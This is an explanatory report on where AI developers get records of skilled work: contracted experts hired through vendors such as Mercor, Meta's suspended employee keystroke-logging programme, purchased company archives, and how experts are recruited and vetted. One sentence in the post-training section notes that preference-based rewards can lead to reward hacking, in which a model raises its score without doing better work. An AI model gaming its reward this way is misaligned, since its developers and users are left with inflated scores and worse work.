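# Contracted experts as a source of AI training and evaluation data, compared with recording employees' work

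## Why AI developers need records of skilled work, and where they get them

A contracted expert is a professional, such as a lawyer, doctor or banker, who works as an independent contractor on material for training and testing AI models. The expert writes tasks for a model to attempt, grades the model's answers or reviews what other experts have written. AI developers usually get this work through a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages the experts and sells their output. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the vendors, and OpenAI and Meta among their customers.

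A developer can also record skilled work as it happens, starting with its own employees. Contracting experts and recording work both address a shortage of records of skilled work, which results from how developers finish training a model.

### What post-training needs

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a vast amount of it, much from the internet. This gives the model broad knowledge but leaves it unreliable at carrying out requests. Further training, called post-training, shapes how it carries out tasks. Developers do this in two main ways, and one piece of office work can illustrate both. Suppose a bank's client wants to buy a packaging manufacturer and asks what the business is worth. A banker forecasts the cash the manufacturer will produce over the coming years and discounts it, because money is worth less if it arrives later or is less certain to arrive.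 She then checks the result against the prices of similar companies and writes a memo with a price range and her reasons.

The simpler way is imitation, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning. Somebody writes a request and a complete, good answer to it, and training makes the model more likely to give similar answers to similar requests. According to Contrary Research, a venture investor's publication, these examples range from summaries, which generalists can write, to full legal analyses and financial models, which specialists write. For the valuation, one example would consist of the client's question, the manufacturer's accounts, and the banker's finished spreadsheet and memo.

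Reinforcement learning can train a model without giving it a finished answer to imitate. The model makes several attempts at a request, a grader scores each one, and training shifts the model towards the attempts that scored well. The difficult part is scoring them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that developers often use the method on mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer, for instance against a known solution.

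No software can do that for the memo. Two competent bankers may value the packaging company differently and both have a defensible case, while a third memo with correct arithmetic may be worthless because it assumes that demand for cardboard will double. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a paper on automatic feedback for essays, similarly argues that a single yes-or-no rule for written work gives the model too coarse a signal to learn from. An older method asks people which of two answers they prefer and rewards the model for producing the kind they tend to choose. *Beyond Score Prediction* objects that these preferences are highly subjective and can lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing better work. More recent research uses rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that an expert can write for one task and a second model can apply. *From Holistic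 Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining rubric scores for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed ones did better than using either alone.

Once the criteria exist, applying them costs very little. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training a small open model on about 320 prompts from a set that averages 7.4 expert-curated criteria per prompt. The model's average training score rose from 0.774 on the first pass through the data to 0.825 on the third, then slipped. The grading model cost about $12 to run. That figure excludes the experts' time, which faster chips don't make cheaper.

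Developers lack both good answers for models to imitate and good grading for reinforcement learning. Finished memos appear on the web, but seldom with the question, accounts and spreadsheet behind them, and hardly ever with a banker's judgment of their quality. Tests are scarce too. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 29 public benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a grading method, used to compare models) and finds that only 208 of 923 US occupations have at least one task covered by five or more prompts. Mercor sells this sort of material, and its count omits any tests developers keep private, so the real gap is probably smaller. Coverage is also uneven, reaching 33 of 48 business and financial occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

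Some of the gap may close without people. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) presents a method that improved a model's creative writing with no human preference data and no stronger model to learn from. Human readers preferred the result to the original model's writing 70.5% of the time, and the method improved on the original model by 14.6% on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. The method works where judging work is easier than producing it, which seems plausible for a short story but is perhaps only half true for a valuation. Any careful reader can catch a broken formula, but knowing whether a 9% discount rate suits a packaging company takes much the same knowledge as choosing the rate did.

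### Four sources

Developers can get examples and tests of skilled work from four places, and the same valuation would look quite different coming from each.

A work trace is a record left by someone doing their ordinary job, such as keystrokes, clicks, screenshots, messages, documents and changes to code. Meta announced in April 2026 that it would log its employees' keystrokes and clicks, saying that models that operate computers need "real examples of how people actually use them" (quoted in Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026). It has since suspended the programme, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026). A trace of the valuation would preserve the order of the work, including the accounts the banker opened first, the formula she mistyped and fixed, and the growth forecast she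 cut from 6% to 4% after a phone call. It would omit the call, and perhaps with it the reason for the cut, but would include the client's confidential accounts in full. AI developers also employ few investment bankers. A developer might record its own finance staff when they weigh up an acquisition, but for a steady supply of valuations it would need traces from a bank.

In assigned data work, a company has its employees write tasks or grade answers as their job, rather than recording them while they do other work. Someone on the developer's finance staff could spend a few days turning the valuation into a task with files, a good answer and a list of what a grader should look for. The reasons would then be written down, and the engineers could ask about them in person. It is hard to tell how common this is. Contrary Research mentions "internal data teams" among the things AI labs relied on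 before Mercor, but gives no numbers.

Contracted experts produce much the same kind of material outside the company. A former banker picks a listed packaging company or invents one, prepares its accounts, writes the client's request, and provides either a model answer or criteria for grading one, such as whether the discount rate reflects the company's debts or whether the memo warns the client about a customer who accounts for a third of sales. Her material includes reasons and a standard of quality, both of which a recording of an employee's work tends to lack. It omits false starts and arguments with colleagues unless she reconstructs them, and it contains no real client's accounts if she honours her confidentiality obligations. Brendan Foody, Mercor's co-founder and chief executive, has presented this as a way around companies that will not share their data. *How AI labs use Mercor to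 get the data companies won’t share* (Zeff, 2025) reports him describing a marketplace that connects AI labs with former employees of investment banks, consultancies and law firms, and suggesting that Goldman Sachs may not like models that could automate its business.

Some companies do sell their records, though, and those that have closed are the easiest to buy from. Google won the internal records of Spirit Airlines in a bankruptcy auction with a bid of $10 million. The records include about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, from which a third party is to strip personal information, according to Bomey (2026), *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*. Google had approval for the purchase by 20 November, according to Broderick (2026), *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (the two reports disagree on whether the sale includes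 frequent-flyer information). Startups get offers as well. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), from the Chinese news agency 财联社, reports that Mercor wrote to the founder of Warmly, a startup, eight days after Warmly announced its sale to a larger company. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's chats, code records, files and meeting transcripts, and the founder refused. Protege, a firm that helps companies sell such data, had handled at least $100 million of deals in 2026 by the middle of August, against about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Most sellers probably get far less than Warmly might have. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, processed nearly 100 deals in a year and recovered a little over $1 million for the founders, or roughly $10,000 a deal.

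If a bank sold its archive, the buyer would get the finished valuation of the packaging company, the emails disputing it, and the same for hundreds of other deals, but nobody would have marked which valuations were sound. Futurism also questions whether records from failed companies are the best preparation for a model that is supposed to succeed in business. Still, Mercor, whose business is selling experts' work, was the second-highest bidder for Spirit's records, at $7.5 million. It evidently expects company archives to provide something its experts do not, or not at that price.

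### From crowd labelling to professionals

The trade in human data began with large crowds of low-paid workers who labelled images, transcribed speech and, later, chose the better of two chatbot replies. Platforms such as Appen sold this work by volume. This suited tasks that most adults can judge, but it became less suitable as models began to write legal arguments and diagnoses whose mistakes only a lawyer or a doctor would notice. Several of the vendors that now supply professionals entered the business because they already had lists of qualified people from recruiting. According to Contrary Research, Mercor started in 2023 by matching programmers in India with American startups, Turing placed software developers until OpenAI hired it to help train models to write code, and Handshake ran a recruiting site for college students before entering the market in 2025. In June 2025 Meta bought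 49% of Scale AI, then the industry's largest labelling platform, for $14.3 billion. OpenAI and Google, which compete with Meta, stopped buying from Scale, and Mercor, Surge and others gained business. By early 2026 the people signed up with Mercor included cooks and osteopaths as well as lawyers and doctors, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

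Estimates of the whole market are poor. Contrary Research puts data labelling of all kinds at $3.8 billion in 2024 and projects $17.1 billion for 2030. It also suggests an opportunity of more than $400 billion a year, which is just 1% of its estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work. The vendors' own revenues are more reliable. Surge took in more than $1.2 billion in 2024 and Scale about $870 million. Mercor's annualized revenue (one month's sales times twelve) rose from $75 million in February 2025 to more than $2 billion in June 2026, the later figure according to Foody, cited in Riley (2026), *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. Drawing on a financial document, Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports actual revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation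 models. About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, according to the same document. 茄子 (2026) relayed these figures in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. They fit reasonably well with The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), which reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, puts Mercor's network at "more than five million experts", so most of them must not be working on any given day. Investors valued the company at $20 billion in November 2026, twice its valuation thirteen months earlier.

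### The case for contracting

Foody divides the knowledge behind skilled jobs into the general way to do a task and the way a particular company does it, using its own systems, policies and standards. He holds that models come with neither. A banker who changes jobs takes the general skill with her, but the bank regards much of the company-specific knowledge as its own. The case for contracting experts is that their general skill is enough, or nearly enough, so a developer can pay for it openly without using recording software or company archives. This argument depends on five premises.

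1. Experts can restate what they know. Away from her old desk, and perhaps years later, the banker can put into a task and its grading criteria the judgement she used on the packaging company.
2. Restating it keeps proprietary data out of models. Proprietary data is information that a company keeps from others and has a legal or commercial interest in protecting, including what its clients entrust to it. The banker's skill goes in, while the manufacturer's accounts and the bank's in-house methods stay out.
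3. The quality suffices. A model that learns from her tasks gets better at real valuations, and a benchmark made of them gives a fair idea of how the model would do in a bank.
4. The cost is bearable. Developers can afford professional rates for enough tasks in enough occupations, and can go on affording them as models improve and easy tasks stop being useful.
5. The terms of work are acceptable. Contracting shifts some risks from companies to individuals, such as the risk that a project ends overnight, and the premise is that the contractors and the law can reasonably accept this.

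These premises affect one another. The more completely the banker describes what she did, the closer she comes to material that belongs to her old employer or its client, so the more fully the first premise holds, the more doubtful the second can become. Higher quality also tends to cost more. The fifth premise is different in kind, because contracting could give a developer everything it wants even if the contractors were treated badly.

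## What recording employees captures

The amount of data a developer needs from contracted experts depends on what it could get by recording people at work. The fullest public example of such recording is Meta's Model Capability Initiative (MCI), a suspended keystroke-logging programme that recorded the company's American staff from April to June 2026.

### What counts as a work trace

A work trace is a by-product of work the employee would have done the same way without being recorded. An engineer who fixes a bug leaves a trace. If her manager tells her to write ten bug-fixing tasks for a model, she is doing assigned data work, even on the same laptop, because her employer asked for the data itself.

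Performance monitoring is harder to separate from recording work to train AI, because the data can be identical. Employers have long logged computer use to catch misconduct or idling, as the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa points out in Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta presented MCI as an extension of its existing monitoring of company devices, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. An employer can use the same keystroke log to train a model or to judge a worker, and can decide to use it differently after collecting it. Meta promised to use the data only to train models.

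Product usage data comes from customers. Facebook has always logged what its users click, and Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* remarks that Meta was now treating its staff the same way. For teaching a model a job, the important difference is that recording employees captures their work across programs. The maker of a spreadsheet program can see at most what a banker does in the spreadsheet, whereas a recorder on her laptop captures her work from the client's accounts to the spreadsheet to the memo.

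### From a recording to a training example

Meta has not explained how it used its recordings, but training a model on recordings usually takes four steps. Suppose the banker valuing the packaging manufacturer had a recorder on her laptop.

In the first step, capture, the software logs each event with its time, such as a click, a keystroke or a switch between windows. It also takes screenshots. Without them, the log would show where an employee clicked but not what they clicked on. MCI took only occasional screenshots, so Meta may have had to work out from other data what many of the clicks were for.

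The next step is to filter out passwords, private messages and other sensitive content. Simple rules can drop anything typed into a password box or ignore programs that aren't on an approved list. They are much worse at recognising a client's accounts, which sit in an approved spreadsheet and look like any other numbers. Removing an employee's name from the log doesn't help much either if she signs her emails. Meta later told staff that it would summarise activity instead of recording the exact words they typed, according to heise online's *After protests*. A summary such as "replied to the client" is safer to keep, but a model can't learn from it how to reply. Losing the exact words doesn't matter if the model only needs to learn how dropdown menus work.

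The developer then cuts the day's log into episodes, and each episode into pairs of what the screen showed and what the person did next. In one pair, the screen shows the forecast with growth at 6%, and the action is a click on that cell. In the next, the cell is selected and the banker types 4%. A person or, more likely, another model also has to write down what the episode was for, since the banker never typed a request. The best guess from the clicks alone might be "lower the growth forecast to 4%", which is accurate but doesn't explain why the banker lowered it.

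The last step is supervised fine-tuning, with actions in place of written answers. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the person's next action, given the goal, the screens so far and the earlier actions. For an episode with goal g, screens s and actions a, training minimises −Σ log p(aₜ | g, s₁…sₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁), summed over the steps t.

Recordings of real work can help a model learn to recover from mistakes. A model trained only on faultless demonstrations can fail after its first mistake, because the screen no longer resembles anything in its training data. When a banker mistypes a formula, gets an error message, undoes it and tries again, the recording shows the model how to recover. However, the developer has to find the mistake and train only on the correction, or the model may learn to mistype as well.

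A trace also records how long an employee spent on each step and how she used her tools. It can show that she spent twenty minutes on one spreadsheet cell, searched for an old email, and copied a figure from a PDF because the system that should have supplied it was down. A contracted expert could include such details in a task, but she would have to remember them, and people tend to forget the steps they do without thinking.

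Recordings include no judgement of quality, so training a model to imitate the banker means using whatever she did as the right answer, even if her valuation was 20% too high. A developer could ask her afterwards why she cut the forecast and whether she still stands by the result, but answering would be assigned data work, paid at a banker's salary.

Recording more work doesn't make up for this. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said in an interview that MCI had gathered too much of the same thing and that variety matters far more, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. The ten-thousandth recording of someone picking a date from a menu adds almost nothing. If he is right, a large workforce in a narrow range of jobs gives a developer less of an advantage than its headcount suggests. A developer that contracts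 experts can at least choose them for variety.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

MCI began inside Meta's AI unit early in 2026, according to Business Standard, and other employees learned of it in April. Reuters reported that a research scientist posted a memo about it on 21 April in a channel for the company's model-building team. The software would log US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related programs and websites, and take occasional snapshots of their screens. Meta wanted its models to get better at tasks like using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. In a memo on 20 April, Bosworth described a larger aim, a company in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Meta confirmed the same week that it would lay off a tenth of its staff.

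When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." According to Platformer, he also confirmed that the software could observe Gmail and suggested that worried staff avoid checking personal email at work. The list of programs and websites ran to more than 200. It included Google Docs, LinkedIn and Wikipedia, according to The Next Web (2026).

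Meta excluded its European staff from recording, but the software still captured any email or direct message they sent to an American colleague, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters on 29 May. Meta also told staff that it would "dissociate" the data from employees' identities and so could not find or delete any one person's records, which European law requires companies to be able to do. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB argued that feeding a chat between colleagues into a model is incompatible with the purpose for which the employer collected it. German courts let employers log keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime. In the United States, no federal law limits the practice, and state laws require at most that employers tell workers about it. A developer could therefore build a recording programme with American staff but hardly with European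 staff, which further reduces the supply of traces.

Paul and Sterling also describe an employee's analysis of MCI's log files, which she made with Anthropic's Claude and which colleagues replicated. She concluded that Meta had attached the tool to its existing security software, which gave it access to code changes, web addresses, clipboard contents and the times when computers slept and woke, and that it stored this data unencrypted. She argued that a developer could use that much data to model how a person does a whole job, including which menu to open and what to do afterwards. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not answer questions about the details.

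Staff resisted from the start. Some ignored the request for consent or found ways to switch the software off, and others handed out flyers at several offices. People working from home complained that MCI used up their monthly internet allowance within days. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition demanding that Meta stop collecting the data. According to the petition's text, which the user zeroonetwothree reposted in *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, employees had asked to see the privacy reviews but received no completed ones. Bosworth had told them that the project had passed "the usual kind" of privacy review.

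Meta relaxed its recording of employees on 2 June or shortly before, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). Employees could now pause the recording for 30 minutes, after which it resumed automatically, and those who handled sensitive material could apply for an exemption. Bosworth later gave an account more favourable to Meta, saying it had added an "infinite pause" a couple of weeks after the launch because it had learned that variety mattered more than volume. But the June memo came six weeks after the announcement, and in it Meta said the pause was meant to let people catch up on personal matters. Staff pressure seems a more likely reason for the change.

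On 18 June, a Meta engineer found that anyone in the company could open databases of MCI material, according to Ticong's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (2026). Meta closed off access within four hours, but the fix failed and the company had to lock the data down again. It announced on 22 June that it was pausing the programme, but the software was still recording that afternoon. The exposed material included private conversations, transcripts, full prompts to AI systems, and "people & performance data", according to internal documents reviewed by Reuters, whose report MyJoyOnline carried. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) reports that Meta rated the incident SEV 2, on a scale where SEV 0 is the worst. The company had no indication that any employee had looked at the data improperly. Bosworth said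 that a researcher working with a processed version of the data had put it in the wrong place, and that nobody outside the company had broken in.

Ordinary mistakes like this one are a large part of the risk. A recording programme copies everything sensitive that appears on an employee's screen and passes it to researchers who need to handle it. The presence of performance data also shows how hard it is to keep training separate from monitoring. Meta had promised not to use the recordings to assess anyone, but a recorder on a manager's laptop can still capture the assessments the manager writes there.

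In July, 26 employees whom Meta had chosen for dismissal sued the company. According to Fortune (2026), they claim that Meta used AI systems, together with keystroke and activity data, to select people for layoffs, and that this fell hardest on those on medical, parental or family leave. They also allege in their complaint that MCI ran before Meta announced it and sometimes captured voice, video and location, according to HRD's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*. Meta replied that people, not AI, made the decisions, but those people could still have had access to activity data. HR Grapevine (2026) reports that the plaintiffs must pursue their claims individually because their contracts require arbitration. The public may therefore never see the evidence.

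According to the latest reports, from mid-September, MCI is suspended but not cancelled. Meta has made the programme's return conditional on better data protection and has indicated that participation would then be optional. It has not said whether it trained any model on the data it collected. Bosworth's remarks suggest that Meta at least processed the recordings, since a researcher was working with them and somebody had noticed how repetitive they were. But Meta has not shown that the recordings improved any model, so MCI is much better evidence of the drawbacks of recording employees than of the benefits.

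### Engineers' code and employees' tax returns

The Information reports in *How Microsoft, Meta, xAI Get AI Training Data From Their Employees* that Microsoft also gets training data from its employees. Its engineers' code would be the obvious source, but there is little public detail on which code Microsoft uses or how.

Among work traces, code has the fewest of the gaps found in screen recordings. A software team usually writes down the problem before anyone fixes it, so the goal is on record. The engineer describes her change, a colleague comments on it and approves or rejects it, and automated tests check that the program still works. A developer can give a model the code from before the fix and the description of the problem, then run the tests on whatever it produces. This turns ordinary work into a task with a grading method, without a keystroke logger or a contracted expert. The descriptions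 can be terse, however, and reviewers sometimes approve poor code. Banks keep no record this complete of a valuation. The nearest equivalents are comments in the margin of the memo and the minutes of the committee that approved the deal, and neither comes with a test that a computer can run. Traces are therefore a stronger alternative to contracted experts in software than in finance, law or medicine.

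xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried offering its employees money. Early in 2026 it asked them for their own tax returns, to improve the tax skills of its chatbot Grok before the April filing deadline, and promised $420 in exchange. Two months later it had not paid, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026).

A tax return from an employee is employee data, but it isn't a work trace, because filing her own taxes isn't part of an xAI engineer's job. She may have had an accountant do it, in which case she doesn't have the skill that Grok lacks. Handing over the return isn't assigned data work either, because the document already exists. The offer is more like Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' records, but for a household's records instead of a company's.

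The xAI employee could at least decline to sell personal documents. In June, a Meta employee protested that thousands of staff, including the writer, had opened personal tax and medical documents on their work computers. MCI may have recorded some of the same kinds of documents that xAI was offering to buy, without any payment to the employees, though nobody has confirmed that the exposed data contained any.

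## Who counts as an expert, and how experts are recruited

A company that records its own staff has already hired them to do that work, but a data vendor has to judge from outside who is good at a job, often in a profession none of its recruiters has practised. Vendors and researchers call the people they choose experts, but use the word in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of "expert"

An expert is often someone with a credential, such as a degree or a licence. Credentials are fairly easy to check, and doctors and lawyers may not practise without one. But a credential only shows that someone once met a standard. For example, a person can earn an MBA without ever having valued a company for a client.

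Years of practice are better evidence of expertise, though job titles cover many kinds of work. A banker with ten years' experience may have spent all ten lending to shipping companies. Her years of experience also don't show whether her colleagues trusted her work.

Other recruiters want people in current practice, who know this year's rules, software and market prices. But these people have little time to spare. They also owe duties to their employer and have recent knowledge of its clients' affairs.

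A recruiter can also set a trial task and grade the result. This comes closest to testing what the developer is buying. However, a trial tests both how well the applicant does her job and how well she writes tasks and grading criteria. The marker also needs to know the field, since someone who has never valued a company may pass a fluent valuation that is wrong.

### One applicant's route through Mercor

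凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes how Katya (a pseudonym) came to apply to Mercor. She had worked in content marketing until AI automated much of the work. On LinkedIn, she found an advertisement for copywriters posted by another company, Crossing Hurdles. The link led to a Mercor page with instructions to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI called Melvin. She thought it looked like a scam and closed the tab. A few weeks later, still out of work, she was invited to apply and did so.

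Mercor also recruits through referrals from its own contractors. Since January 2026, anyone who refers a new contractor has received 20% of the new contractor's earnings on hourly projects, up to a cap, according to Mercor's *Instant Work Offers*.

The AI interview does much of what a human recruiter would do. Mercor's *AI Interview* describes it as the "standard and only method for screening candidates", although Mercor also uses written tests and, on some projects, paid trials. Most interviews take about 20 minutes. Katya's interviewer seemed to have read her résumé and asked specific questions about it. An applicant for finance work reported on Glassdoor (2026) 30 to 45 minutes of questions on working capital, enterprise value (the value of a business including its debt) and a banker's daily routine. The AI based most questions on the applicant's previous answer, and one interview counted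 for several finance roles.

Applicants can practise as often as they like and can retake the real interview up to three times. Only the latest attempt counts, though hiring managers can see how many retakes someone has used. Interviews are in English unless the listing specifies another language, and Mercor advises applicants to avoid long pauses because the AI may interrupt. This favours people who speak English quickly and fluently. A banker who stops to think before naming a discount rate may score worse than one who answers immediately, even though she may well be the better banker.

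Mercor automates this stage because it handles so many applicants. By February 2025 it had conducted more than 100,000 interviews and evaluated 468,000 applicants, according to Kim in *Mercor*, Contrary Research's profile of the company. At 20 minutes each, 100,000 interviews would take human recruiters about 33,000 hours. If Kim's figures are right, Mercor probably judged most applicants without an interview, presumably on their résumés. Kim also reports that Mercor had more than 30,000 active contractors in October 2025. That is about 6% of the February applicant total, but it isn't an acceptance rate, because many of those contractors may have applied after February and others had probably already left.

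On some projects, the next step is a paid trial that resembles the real work and typically takes four to six hours. According to Mercor's *Work Trials*, the project lead accepts or rejects applicants based on the quality of their answers and gives no individual feedback. Each person gets only one such trial. Mercor also runs a "Rubric Academy" on writing grading criteria, which suggests it doesn't expect good lawyers or doctors to have this skill already. It doesn't pay people to attend while they are still applying.

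Katya received an offer a few weeks after her interview, and her account mentions no trial. The offer required her to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. According to Mercor's *ID Verification*, the company also checks each contractor's identity using a government document and a short selfie video, and in most cases repeats the check with every new offer.

It is less clear whether anyone checks degrees. The summary of Mercor's *Background Check* lists "credential" verification, and the identity page says the background check covers employment and education. But the detailed list has only criminal records, sanctions and watchlists, lawsuits, and professional disciplinary databases for finance and law. These could reveal that a lawyer has lost her licence, but not that someone has made up an MBA. A pass stays valid for five years. Before signing, contractors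 tick a box to confirm that their profile is up to date, and according to Mercor's *Project Onboarding*, their signature confirms that it is accurate. Mercor may check degrees for particular projects, but it seems to take at least some credentials on trust.

Katya signed at once and joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and grading criteria. The project paused two days later, and a supervisor then announced it was over. Within days Mercor offered her another project, with a briefing 45 minutes after she signed, at half past six on a Sunday evening.

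She hadn't needed a second interview because Mercor reuses results across similar roles. Its matching system can also suggest people for jobs they haven't applied for, based on their work history, skills, and earlier interviews and assessments. Mercor collects endorsements from fellow contractors in weekly surveys and when projects end, according to its help index. Project leads can remove people who miss deadlines or need repeated revisions, and may first give them a trial period with set targets, according to Mercor's *Project Offboarding*. Other vendors have similar rules. Turing's *Project Offboarding* says a project's end won't affect a contractor's status unless the reason was performance or integrity. iMerit's *Project Release and Termination* allows for people to return even after concerns about their performance.

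### How researchers choose experts

Researchers who build benchmarks often recruit through vendors too, but describe their selection in more detail. *Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, drew on more than 1,000 professionals in fields such as finance, law, education and medicine. For *ProfBench* (2025), Wang, Jung and colleagues had 38 people from eight countries write and grade tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The table compares their criteria with those of an ordinary vendor job, Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, whose advertisement calls everyone on the project an expert despite the job's title.

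| Meaning of "expert" | Mercor, generalist job | *Xpertbench* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Current or recent master's studies, or a bachelor's degree from a "prestigious institution" | Many hold professional licences; about 61% come from leading Chinese universities | PhD, MBA or equivalent work experience |
| Years of practice | Two to three, for those with only a bachelor's degree | At least three | 5.24 on average since the highest degree |
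| Current practice | Not required | Active researchers and experienced practitioners | People working in their field |
| Measured performance | A 3-minute AI interview and a short paid assessment | An exam in the field, then a trial task that a senior annotator reviews | A test of field knowledge and of the annotation work |

Experts' credentials can look more impressive in a summary than they turn out to be. Wang and colleagues label half their tasks "Finance MBA" or "Consulting MBA", but only seven of their 38 annotators (18.4%) hold an MBA. Another 17 have a PhD, and the other 14 have related degrees and work experience. *Xpertbench* reports 163 medical licences in its pool of experts, but the benchmark has only 75 healthcare tasks. Even if a different doctor wrote each task, more than half of the licence holders wrote none, though they may have reviewed other people's work.

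The ByteDance team also had to train its professionals to tell an exam question from a task someone might do at work. They had all worked in their professions for at least three years, so the difference apparently isn't obvious even to people who do such tasks for a living.

Both groups limited the number of tasks each person could contribute, ByteDance to three and the other group to five. This keeps one banker's habits from becoming the standard for finance. A vendor that needs thousands of tasks in a few weeks would struggle to do the same, and has an incentive to give more work to its fastest experts.

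### Who does the work

Foody's pitch to AI labs featured former employees of investment banks, consultancies and law firms. bianet describes a more mixed workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and other creative workers, full-time employees with a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. According to Kim, Mercor's contractors came from more than 45 countries by October 2025, with India the largest source and the United States second.

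Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, and several had lost work to the technology they were now helping to train. Chris had written episodes of an unscripted television show until the company began drafting them with ChatGPT. Ernest had tutored students online until a chatbot replaced him. Futurism mentions Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who lost his job in 2024 and now works for Mercor. Such interviews may overstate the share of laid-off workers, because people who still have their main job, such as a surgeon who grades answers on Saturdays, make less interesting stories and have more reason to keep the work private.

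A weak job market for graduates helps the vendors recruit. In August 2025 Handshake found that listings on its site had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per job had risen by 26%, according to 凤凰网.

It is hard to tell from the size of a vendor's network who does the work. According to Kim, Surge has about a million annotators, Turing more than three million developers and Handshake 18 million students and alumni. Scale AI advertises more than 700,000 people with degrees. These totals may include anyone the vendor can contact, whether or not they have passed a test. Mercor's network of five million is more than ten times the number of applicants it had evaluated by February 2025. But Dzieza reported in March 2026 that only about 30,000 people worked for Mercor each week.

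A project's schedule also affects who can work on it. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes Dzieza's description of workers rejoicing when new tasks arrived at seven in the evening, and of one asking how long the tasks would last to decide whether to sleep. People with full-time jobs can seldom work like that, so urgent projects favour people who are out of work, whose knowledge of current practice gradually becomes outdated. Projects that let people choose their hours should attract more practising professionals. Mercor's generalist job, at 10 to 20 hours a week, is closer to that.

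### Three hard cases

Suppose a banker retired in 2015 after thirty years of valuing companies. She has the degree and the experience, and would probably do well in the interview, since the meaning of enterprise value hasn't changed. But since 2019, international accounting rules have required companies to put most leases on their balance sheets, which changes how much debt they appear to have. If she missed this, she could write grading criteria that mark a correct valuation as wrong, and a reviewer who had retired around the same time wouldn't notice. She may still be better than most working bankers at spotting an implausible growth forecast. A vendor could use her for that and have a working banker check anything that depends on recent rules.

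A new MBA graduate who has never valued a company for a client is harder to catch. Questions about enterprise value and working capital, like those the Glassdoor applicant faced, are standard textbook material. A trial would expose her only if it included a real valuation and a practitioner marked it. She might do well at checking answers against someone else's criteria, but she would have to guess a lot when writing her own.

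Many occupations have no standard credential. According to 凤凰网, vendors have advertised for private detectives, rental-counter staff and a specialist in North American teenage humour who could explain jokes in clear, logical language. For such roles, recruiters can rely on almost nothing except experience and trial tasks. Requiring a degree can exclude the better candidate. Mercor's generalist job, for example, was open to a master's student with no bookkeeping experience but not to a bookkeeper who left school at sixteen and has kept companies' accounts for twenty years. Wang and colleagues accepted "equivalent experience", but they still seem to have recruited only people with degrees.

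An expert in a task is probably best defined as someone who has done it recently and can pass a trial marked by another person who has also done it recently. Credentials are still an easy way to find such people, and a developer may want licensed doctors to work on its medical data for legal reasons or for appearances.

### Do interviews and credentials predict good data?

Mercor presents its interview as consistent and fair, but an interview that treats everyone alike can still pick the wrong people. Kim argues that better vetting leads to better placements, and that data from those placements improves the matching. This is a plausible account of how the business should work, but it includes no measurements of whether it works that way.

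Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how well selection works. Their annotators had the required degrees or experience and had passed a test, yet reviewers marked 41.4% of the annotators' grading criteria as needing improvement at some stage. The researchers take this as a sign of strict reviewing, but it also means that careful selection still left reviewers much to fix. A developer buying data should therefore probably ask more about how a vendor reviews work than about how it interviews applicants. The result doesn't show that credentials are useless, because nobody without them wrote criteria for comparison.

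Agreement was much better once the criteria existed. In 1,127 cases, two more annotators with the same expertise judged again whether an answer met a particular criterion. Their agreement reached 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Qualified people can evidently apply a clear criterion in almost the same way. Careful readers without the qualifications might too, but the experiment didn't include any.

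Mercor could test its interview much more directly, since it has interview results and records of later work. Comparing these for its contractors would probably understate how well the interview predicts quality, because most people who did badly in it never got any work. For a fairer test, Mercor could give the paid trial to a random sample of applicants who failed the interview, then have practising professionals mark their work alongside that of applicants who passed, without knowing who had passed. A few hundred trials of four to six hours each would be enough to reveal a large difference.

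## What experts are paid and what a finished task costs

Vendors advertise what they pay experts by the hour but seldom publish what they charge developers for a finished task. Estimating that price requires the hourly rate, the time a task takes, the share of tasks that reviewers reject and the vendor's cut.

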